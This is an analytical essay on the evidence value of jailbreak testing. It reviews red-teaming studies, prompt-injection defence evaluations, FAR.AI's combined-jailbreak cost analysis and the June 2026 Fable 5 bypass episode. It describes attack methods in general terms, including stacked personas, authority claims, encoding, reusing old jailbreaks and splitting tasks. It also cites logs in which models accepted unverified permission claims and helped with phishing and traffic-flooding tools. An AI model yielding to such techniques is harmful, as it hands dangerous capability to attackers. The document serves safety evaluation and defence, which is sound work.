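The times in the table are for experts, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a jailbreak like the one that took its experts seven hours. Half an hour of probing by the ransomware user may be equivalent to only a few minutes by an expert. If so, it would not reliably rule out even the ten-minute model.

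Knowing a language other than English can also give a tester an advantage that has little to do with technical skill. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes an exercise in which participants tried to get a model to reveal a protected phrase. In one example, this took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but in Khmer the model revealed the phrase at once in reply to a simple question. Testing only in English would not have found this weakness, however long it ran, though a single example doesn't show how large the difference between languages usually is.

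Incentives affect both how hard people try and what they report. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the bounty programme, or about $20 per estimated hour. Participants qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Someone who could sell a jailbreak for more, or who wanted to use it, would have had a reason to keep it private, and the count of successes includes only those that people reported.

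Different people's hours of testing can overlap, as the ransomware user's rewordings did. If most of the 183 participants began with the same well-known jailbreaks, the true bound would be looser than one success per 1,000 hours.

Shared knowledge can also make a later attacker much faster, as it did in the institute's ten-minute test. If the details of the seven-hour jailbreak leaked, reusing it would presumably take minutes until the company fixed the weakness. In an analysis of a red-teaming competition, the US standards agency NIST reports that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. A person who spends thirty hours breaking the best-protected model may therefore need very little time to break several others.

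## People and automated attackers against the same systems

Since 2024, several groups have tested the same systems with both human and automated attacks, and each kind often succeeded where the other had failed. A model that refuses a person twenty times may therefore still comply under an automated attack.

### Thirty challenges on a practice site

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried entirely by hand and 69.5% of those where a program made at least some of the attempts. Only 347 of the roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairings (5.2%) involved a program.

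The users chose their own method, so automation may explain only part of the automated attacks' success. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more than the average user, and someone who takes the time to write one is more persistent than a visitor who types a few prompts and leaves. Mulla and colleagues point out that the choice also depended on the challenge, since people who can solve one by hand in five minutes have no reason to automate it.

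Their results for each challenge suggest that the gap isn't explained by users with programs picking easier challenges. If we weight the manual success rate on each challenge by how often users automated that challenge, the average is about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. The users with programs may still have been better attackers.

Automated attackers also made many more attempts than people did. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first figure can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because it would imply about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 72 per automated session, which is still nine times the manual average. More attempts alone can raise the success rate a great deal, as the studies of repeated sampling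 found.

People were faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. This is partly because of how the researchers sorted the sessions. Crucible's logs don't record whether a person or a program wrote an attempt, so the researchers inferred it from the number, timing and content of the attempts. Their starting rule counted any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so quick successes tended to be classed as manual.

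It is unclear which challenges suit people best. Mulla and colleagues say people are better at creative reasoning and programs at systematic search. Yet by their own figures, people were a median of 13 minutes faster on challenges that required systematic search, while programs were 12 minutes faster on those that connected the model to a database or another tool. Manual success rates were higher than automated ones on only five of the 30 challenges: two involving a limit on the length of the model's answers, two involving the extraction of protected information, and one involving a database. Few users automated their attacks on any of the five, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

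Most Crucible challenges asked users to extract a secret that the model had instructions to keep, and most ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which are very weak by current standards. The percentages therefore don't apply to a current model's refusals, but they do show how often people fail against a system that someone else can beat. At least seven users solved every challenge, yet 41.1% of users never solved any. The median user made 18 attempts in total, about as many as the ransomware user. On one of the hardest challenges, 297 of the 311 people who tried it failed, and they would have been wrong to conclude that the secret was safe.

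### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many Crucible users ran programs that simply tried variations of a prompt. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with much stronger adaptive attacks, choosing for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work.

Of the twelve defences, three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector, and two plant a hidden test that an attack should trip. Only two mainly target jailbreaks. The best attack on RPO, which adds instructions, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests, and the best attack on Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model, succeeded on all of them.

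The other ten defences protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The developers of MetaSecAlign, which retrains the model, had reported that a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The developers of Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test, had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

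They also ran the benchmark's standard fixed attack themselves on the same two models, so the two attacks can be compared directly. The table gives the fixed attack's success rate first and the adaptive search's second.

| Defence | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed / adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
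| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% |
| MELON | Hidden test | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. The test used 80 scenarios, so by the rule of three the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4%. The adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of those scenarios. The 4% bound was correct, but only for more attempts with the same fixed attack.

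When the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, the median number of queries was between 38 and 110, depending on the defence, so someone who stopped after twenty would usually have stopped too soon. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was between 13 and 46.

PIGuard was among the hardest defences to beat, but it made the system much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard. A tester who counts only blocked attacks would not notice this drop.

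### Five hundred people and one search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack AI agents (models that can act through tools such as email). Participants beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the automated search faced the same model and defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
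| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |

Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them missed about seven, and the other two did worse than the automated search, which missed nine. At least one person beat each scenario the search missed, and other people beat all the ones the best contestant missed. So a system was not shown to be secure just because a strong program or a skilled person failed to break it.

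Nasr and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking of people and programs. The contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted the same thing repeatedly, so their average success rate understates what a capable person can do. Comparing people and programs by number of attempts is also unfair, because a program can make hundreds in the time a person takes to write a few. The contestants' perfect score combines the efforts of many people, whereas the automated search ran only once per scenario. Its results varied a lot between runs, so several runs might have closed much of the gap. Individual contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

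An average over submissions can be misleading. In the contest, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, compared with 43.7% with Spotlighting in place. This difference is more likely due to the scoring rules than to Spotlighting making the model easier to attack. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. A few persistent winners could raise the success rate on a challenge even if the model was no weaker.

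### Half an hour with experienced testers

An older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger advantage for people. Experienced testers working for the data company Scale AI attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests, and up to three people could try the same request.

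The researchers ran both human and automated attacks on three defences. People succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%. People also succeeded on 70% of requests against a fourth defence, CYGNET, although its developers had reported that every prompt-based attack they tried failed.

The people had an important advantage because they could send several messages in a conversation, while each automated attack had to work in a single message. More than 91% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. Li and colleagues therefore caution against treating the results as a direct comparison of people and programs. Two of the automated attacks also had an advantage, because they used information from inside the model that an ordinary user can't see.

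Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Because these systems are so weak, an experienced tester's failure after half an hour is some evidence that a model is stronger than they are. For example, if such a tester succeeds on 75% of requests to a weak model, they fail on 25%, whereas they would fail every time on a model that never gives way to them. A failure on a single request is therefore four times as likely with the second model. The ransomware user's failure is weaker evidence, because most of Scale's testers had done pre-release testing on at least three leading models.

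Even these testers struggled with a subject they didn't know. The researchers also asked them to recover biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers found this hard in 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The success rate was still lower than on any of the four defences. Many users probing a model for dangerous biology would have the same difficulty, and their failure might reflect how little biology they know more than how well the model refuses.

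### One message or several

Li's models are old, but follow-up messages also make a large difference with newer ones. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for Cisco, a company that sells security products for AI systems. They sent each model 2,006 single-message prompts and ran 6,986 attacks across all the models in which the attacker could adapt over several messages. These are some of the attack success rates.

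| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Follow-up messages usually helped the attacker, but all three Amazon models resisted attacks better in longer conversations. Turning on reasoning halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast when the attacker could send several messages.

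Cisco, a vendor, ran this test itself and benefits if customers think that models need extra protection. Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts, tested the models without the filters of a finished product, and did not recheck the recorded verdicts. The single-message and multi-message tests also seem to have covered partly different topics, which could account for some of the gaps, though the largest are hard to explain by topic alone. For these reasons, I would not read these percentages as an ordinary user's chance of success.

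If the ransomware user sent each of the twenty versions in a new conversation rather than all in one, they tested only how the model handles a single message. The result is a poor guide to what would have happened if they had kept talking.

### Rare successes against models that all failed

People can reliably beat a model even when most of their attempts fail, as a public competition in March and April 2025 showed. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents, to break their rules. Just over 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, but participants got every model to show every kind of behaviour the organisers had asked for.

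If each attempt had a 3.4% chance of success, twenty attempts in a row would all fail about half the time. The real share would be higher because some tasks were harder than others. Twenty straight failures were therefore an ordinary result for a typical participant, even though every model proved beatable.

Many of the tasks involved actions such as leaking a patient's records, so they tested more than refusals. In the tasks closest to the ransomware request, participants asked directly for prohibited content, such as malicious code, and succeeded in 4.8% of sessions. When they hid instructions in material that the agent read, the success rate for prohibited content was 15.9%. Someone typing into a chat window tests only direct requests, which succeeded less often.

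Afterwards, the organisers selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models failed on 20 to 60% of behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them, including models that had not been in the competition. These were fixed attacks, like the one that never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but they came from people who had spent a month learning what worked. Anyone with a collection like this can often succeed within ten attempts without devising a new attack.

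### Whether people will keep up

These contests date from 2024 and 2025, and the relative success of people and programs may have changed since. Panfilov and colleagues expect people to fall behind. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to measure the capability of their AI attackers and targets, and fitted a curve that predicts an attack's success from the gap between the attacker's score and the target's.

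They then treated a human attacker as a model with a fixed score of 89.8%. The curve predicts that people will succeed less often as new models approach and pass that score.

An exam score is a crude measure of someone's ability to manipulate a model, and Panfilov and colleagues found that social-science scores predicted attacking success better than scores in science and mathematics. In the Gray Swan competition, a model's capability also had little consistent relationship to its resistance to human attackers. The forecast for people is therefore doubtful. The finding that more capable AI attackers succeed more often rests on direct measurements, and it implies that automated attacks will improve as the models behind them do. If so, a person's failure to break a model in half an hour will become weaker evidence about whether an automated attack would succeed.

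### What attackers typed in practice

The best argument for informal probing is that many real attackers seem to do much the same. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, analyzes prompt logs and other files left by people using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It reports no sophisticated tricks for getting past refusals. Most of the time, the attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

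In one case, a model objected that a bulk-email scheme was close to phishing, a fraud in which messages impersonate someone the recipient trusts. The operator replied that the recipients were the site's own former users. The model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. Other attackers described their work as a hacking competition or split a job across several sessions.

The ransomware user also changed the stated purpose and claimed a professional reason. If the logs are typical, those attempts resemble common misuse much more closely than an 800-query search does. A success would be alarming because many other people would find the same method. Twenty refusals would mean some of the most common approaches had failed, at least for that request and in that product.

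But it is hard to say how typical the logs are. Talos describes its collection only as "a significant corpus" and doesn't give the number of attackers or sessions, or the refusal rate. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers accidentally exposed the files online, so careless attackers are probably over-represented, and more careful ones may use methods that the logs don't show. People who gave up after a refusal may also have left fewer files.

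The logs also come from a field where claims of permission are often true. Security researchers need to attack systems to protect them, and some people in the logs appear to have been doing legitimate work. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models were in a difficult position because they have to support such research. A model that accepts an unverified claim about testing a website might still refuse a similar claim about a biological weapon.

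Models refused in some of these cases. One declined to run an attack on a live website and asked for written authorisation. Another began to resist helping to flood other people's servers with traffic, but only after it had supplied the basic tool. When a third refused to look for weaknesses in an app, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

The attackers' requests were also much harder to recognise as harmful than those of the ransomware user, who asked for ransomware by name. The person who wanted to flood servers with traffic began by asking for help with testing a home network. The operators of a more advanced system, Hephaestus, divided their campaigns into small tasks for more than a dozen AI agents and described each one in neutral language. Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. A model could therefore refuse all twenty versions of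 the ransomware request and still help someone who asks for the parts separately.

Informal probing is therefore most useful for checking whether a model gives way to an unskilled attacker with a simple excuse. Varying both the request and the excuse would make the test more realistic. Even if the model refused every time, the user would learn little about how it would respond to an attacker with an adaptive program. Such an attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in three-quarters of scenarios, after the standard attack had failed in every scenario.

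## Fifteen hundred attacks on frontier models: the FAR.AI test of July 2026

Most of the attackers in the Talos logs relied on one simple excuse. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested prompts that each combined several tricks. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 combinations against the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They recorded how many combinations worked on each model, so we can calculate what someone who tried only ten would probably have seen.

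### Building and screening the attacks

FAR.AI started with 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly taken from published research, code repositories and online communities. It adapted them because companies often patch well-known jailbreaks. Twenty-three contain the request itself, for example inside a fictional document. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a claim of authority. Seventeen change its form, for instance by encoding the text, and six are follow-up messages with fixed wording. Each attack uses one of the 23, any number of the 21, at most one of the 17 and sometimes a follow-up, which allows more than 100 million valid combinations.

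In an interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that many of the most effective techniques resemble conning a gullible person, but they are combined because almost none work alone. If the ransomware user changed only one thing at a time, they may have tried several of the right techniques without combining them.

A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced attacker then chose another 500 based on what tends to work, with the same even spread. Neither set was designed for a particular model, and the attacks did not change in response to the models' answers.

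The 360 requests cover five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical questions that don't mention a harmful purpose but whose answers have little legitimate use. The other half state the harmful purpose openly. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and disagreed most about the chemical and explosive requests, some of which may have legitimate uses. When FAR.AI asked each of the four models to classify the requests, the models labelled every request harmful or blocked it, except for one that Grok 4.5 classed as safe.

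Running every combination on every request and model would have taken about 2.2 million attempts. FAR.AI used a three-stage funnel instead:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and went forward in that domain if it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them, or 54.

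The first stage alone took 240,000 attempts. It should have discarded few good attacks, because a combination that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight, the threshold for passing. A combination that works on only 40% still has a 41% chance of passing, so the later stages were necessary.

### The successes the evaluator missed

Three automated evaluators judged each response on whether it complied, whether it addressed the original request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three to count as a success. FAR.AI's own testers then labelled 600 responses by hand. The evaluators had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses the testers judged harmless and missed 23.6% of those the testers judged real successes.

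These figures may slightly understate the evaluators' errors. The initial error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Reviewers then rechecked, blind, the 84 responses on which people and evaluators disagreed, and sided with the evaluators on 18, but nobody rechecked the responses on which they agreed. For the two weaker models, the sample also contained about as many flagged responses as unflagged ones. If most responses in the full test were unflagged, which seems likely, the evaluators missed more than 23.6% of the successes.

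With a threshold of 75%, missed successes can cause an effective attack to fail the test. If the evaluators missed 23.6% of successes equally across combinations, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%. In biology they missed 33%, so under the same assumption a perfect attack would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because 77% of the expert's combinations passed on Grok 4.5, and they are probably concentrated among vaguer or less complete answers. Even so, the test's failure to find a universal jailbreak is less convincing in biology than in the other domains.

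The evaluators' miss rate for the strongest models is unknown because testers checked 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second look, found no successful attacks.

### Direct requests and combined attacks

FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, to simulate someone who keeps repeating a question. The table compares these results with those of the two searches.

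| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered at least once in ten direct attempts, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly half of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, even though it looks as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol when asked directly. Even Grok, the weakest of the four, gave no successful answer to 345 of the 360 requests. Someone who picks one of these requests at random and asks it ten times is therefore only 1.04 times as likely to fail every time with Fable 5 as with Grok.

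A plain request for ransomware would probably have revealed even less. None of the four models complied with any of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose, in ten attempts each. According to Cognitive Revolution, once FAR.AI applied a jailbreak, such requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones. An openly malicious request is therefore a poor test, because it is easy to recognise and a model that refuses it may still be easy to jailbreak.

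The refusals also came from different parts of the systems. Fable 5's filter blocked every direct request before the model generated anything, so this kind of testing would reveal nothing about the model's own training, only about the filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's filter blocked at least 80% of the biological and cyber requests but few of the others, most of which the model itself refused.

### What ten tries would show

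Suppose someone tries ten of FAR.AI's random combinations on Grok 4.5. Of the 1,000 that FAR.AI drew, 63 were universal jailbreaks, so the chance that ten include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 = 48%

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 in 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, so someone who tried ten would have only a 17% chance of finding one. They would need to try about 165 to have a 95% chance, compared with 47 for Grok.

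The results are very different if the ten come from the expert's list. Of those 500 combinations, 231 were universal on Gemini, so the chance that ten drawn at random include none is 0.538^10, or about 0.2%. For Grok it is about one in 2.4 million. Ten of the expert's combinations are as informative about Gemini as roughly 340 random ones. If none of the ten worked, that would be strong evidence that the model was not as weak as Gemini, whereas ten random failures would be weak evidence. The choice of attempts therefore matters most in a short test.

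These calculations count only universal jailbreaks. A combination can fail on most of a domain's requests and still get an answer to the one the user cares about, so people would see narrow successes more often than the percentages suggest. But FAR.AI counted a combination as universal if it reached 75% in any of the five domains, so a user interested only in cyberattacks would be less likely to try one that was universal in that domain.

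Ordinary users also don't draw from this pool, and their own ideas could be worse than FAR.AI's random combinations, which consist of techniques that someone thought promising. Some of these techniques involve writing the system prompt or inventing earlier turns of the conversation, which an attacker can do through the API but someone using a chat app usually can't. The ten-try figures are best read as illustrating how easily a short test can miss a weakness that a larger one finds repeatedly.

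### Where the $14,200 comes from

The headline costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the work of collecting and programming the 67 building blocks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as extracting harmful information in every domain, which overstates the full results. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one domain, and neither search found one for biology on Grok 4.5.

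A simple average doesn't work for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because it would mean dividing by zero. FAR.AI used a second method for them, which in simplified form is

average cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per success

The full formula also raises the cost when successful attacks are near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses. When the search found nothing, FAR.AI applied the rule of three and assumed that up to three successes would have been compatible with the result. For 1,000 random combinations, that means at most one success per 333. Dividing the published bound of about $14,200 by 333 gives about $43 per combination. That covers the 103 attempts, at 41 cents each, that FAR.AI calculated an attacker needs to confirm that a combination is reliably universal.

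But a sensible attacker would not make 103 attempts with every combination. FAR.AI models an attacker who first tries each combination on eight requests and drops those that work on fewer than half. Against a model that refuses almost everything, nearly all combinations would fail this screen, so the average should be close to eight attempts per combination. At the same price per attempt, the bound would fall to about $1,100. The published bound is $14,200 with or without the screen, so FAR.AI appears to have calculated it using all 103 attempts for every combination. The bound is also the same for every model, although the formula depends on each model's price.

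| How FAR.AI calculated the cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent per universal jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | No figure |
| Attacker who screens first | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | Over $14,200 |
| Attacker who fully tests every combination | $719–$954 | About $1,900–$6,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges in the last two rows cover four domains and leave out biology, where no model had a universal jailbreak. When FAR.AI says that costs vary more than a hundredfold, it is comparing the $58 in the first row with the $14,200 in the others. The last row is a fairer comparison, and it shows a gap of at least 15-fold between Grok and the two strongest models. The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the size of the gaps, because it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

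The $14,200 is also a lower limit on the average cost, and an individual attacker could spend less. If one random combination in 333 were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first hundred tried.

### Zero in a thousand

For a model with no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations, FAR.AI calculates a 95% interval for the true share using the standard Wilson method. The upper end is about 0.4%, slightly higher than the 0.3% given by the rule of three. An attacker needs only one working combination, and 0.4% of a pool of 100 million would be 400,000, though many would be near-duplicates.

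The bound also applies only to this pool, so it doesn't cover a core strategy that FAR.AI left out or the expert's 500 choices, which were not a random sample. FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, but such attacks have often beaten systems that resisted every fixed one.

There is good evidence that models can pass this test and still have universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI changed its safeguards afterward, so the institute and FAR.AI did not test identical systems. Still, Gleave estimates that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. FAR.AI's result probably means that low-effort, fixed attacks no longer work well on these models, which is a real improvement,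 but it does not show that the models have no universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's relationship with the companies is another reason for some caution. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes FAR.AI as a pre-release tester for many frontier developers. If Anthropic or OpenAI had already received similar attacks from FAR.AI and fixed the weaknesses those attacks exposed, passing this test would be weaker evidence of robustness, for the reason Hamlet and Taylor gave about software. The companies would still have fixed those weaknesses, which the developers of Grok and Gemini evidently had not done.

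The test also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and was switched to an older Claude model because the question counted as biology. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that accounts for unnecessary refusals by combining how often models refuse harmful requests, including under common jailbreaking techniques, with how often they answer harmless ones.

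### Newer models

The models in FAR.AI's test are no longer the newest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of their successors, though it measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds instead of looking for universal jailbreaks. On requests about chemical weapons, the success rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 13% of the time on Astra and 44% on Neon.

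Gray Swan also ran a public contest with 24 models in the second half of November. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Under the same assumption, twenty attempts in a row would all fail 94% of the time against Terra and 9% of the time against Nemotron. Twenty straight failures would therefore be reasonable evidence that a model is not as weak as Nemotron.

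### Finding the weak areas

The random search found far fewer jailbreaks than the expert, but it was a good guide to where the expert would succeed. Timm and colleagues compared the two methods' average success rates on Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains. Across those ten model-domain pairs, the rank correlation was 0.93, so the pairs fall in almost the same order under either method. The researchers conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively instead of finding new kinds.

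This is encouraging for crude testing. A company could run a cheap random search to find the domains with weak safeguards, then ask experts to concentrate on those. But the correlation rests on only ten pairings, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.98. Both methods also drew on the same 67 building blocks, so they could easily miss the same weaknesses. The correlation doesn't apply to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each random average came from 1,000 combinations, so a user's twenty attempts would give a much noisier estimate.

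The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but it found such jailbreaks in all four other domains on both Grok and Gemini. Someone who tested Gemini only on biology might have thought it as well protected as Fable 5. Gleave says biology is better protected because companies began with biological safeguards, which take about a year to prepare for release, and because the line between harmful and legitimate questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry.

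Progress can be just as uneven. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, the earlier model, and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A user who repeated an old biology test on the new model would have seen a real improvement and might have wrongly assumed that it extended to cyberattacks.

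Whether the API blocks a request or the model itself refuses it can give a user a hint about these differences, though an unreliable one. Gemini's API blocked 97 to 100% of direct biological requests before the model answered, but almost none in the other domains, where the jailbreaks turned up. GPT-5.6 Sol's API also let nearly all the chemical requests reach the model, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak there.

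### An old jailbreak that still worked

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

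Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were useful. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of the requests for its July test.

The old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without random search or expert selection. The ransomware user could have found it in fifteen minutes and had nearly every later request answered. If they had spent the whole half hour rewording the request instead, they would quite possibly have seen twenty refusals. The jailbreak needed only an ordinary prompt, while the other two attacks also required control over the system prompt or the start of the model's reply. FAR.AI ran all three through DeepSeek's API, so the results in DeepSeek's own app might differ.

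Trying known jailbreaks for a model's predecessor is therefore a sensible first step in a short test. If one works, the tester has found a serious weakness with little effort, and with an open model the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. If none works, the tester should try adapting them, as FAR.AI did in July.

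## One reported bypass and its consequences: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a month before FAR.AI's test, Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market for more than two weeks because researchers at Amazon had found one way around some of its safeguards. The US government treated their finding as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor and said weaker models could produce the same results.

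| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| Within days | A well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posts screenshots of answers attributed to Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the US treasury secretary about the bypass |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic turns off both models for everyone |
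| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### What testers had found by launch day

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that an external bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The formula used for Anthropic's earlier programmes gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. The result doesn't limit how common narrow jailbreaks could be, so Amazon's later finding didn't contradict it.

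Anthropic also defined a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. A technique that worked on 75% of requests about explosives would have counted as universal in FAR.AI's test but might not have met Anthropic's definition.

Two other results in the announcement show how much the tester matters. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies, the head of the institute's red team, as writing that it got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several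 steps of a malicious task that involved tool use.

### Amazon's report and the order

For *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Fortune interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides of the dispute. According to their account, Amazon notified Anthropic of the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

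The letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government has made only part of its reasoning public. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he didn't describe the technical finding behind that fear. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

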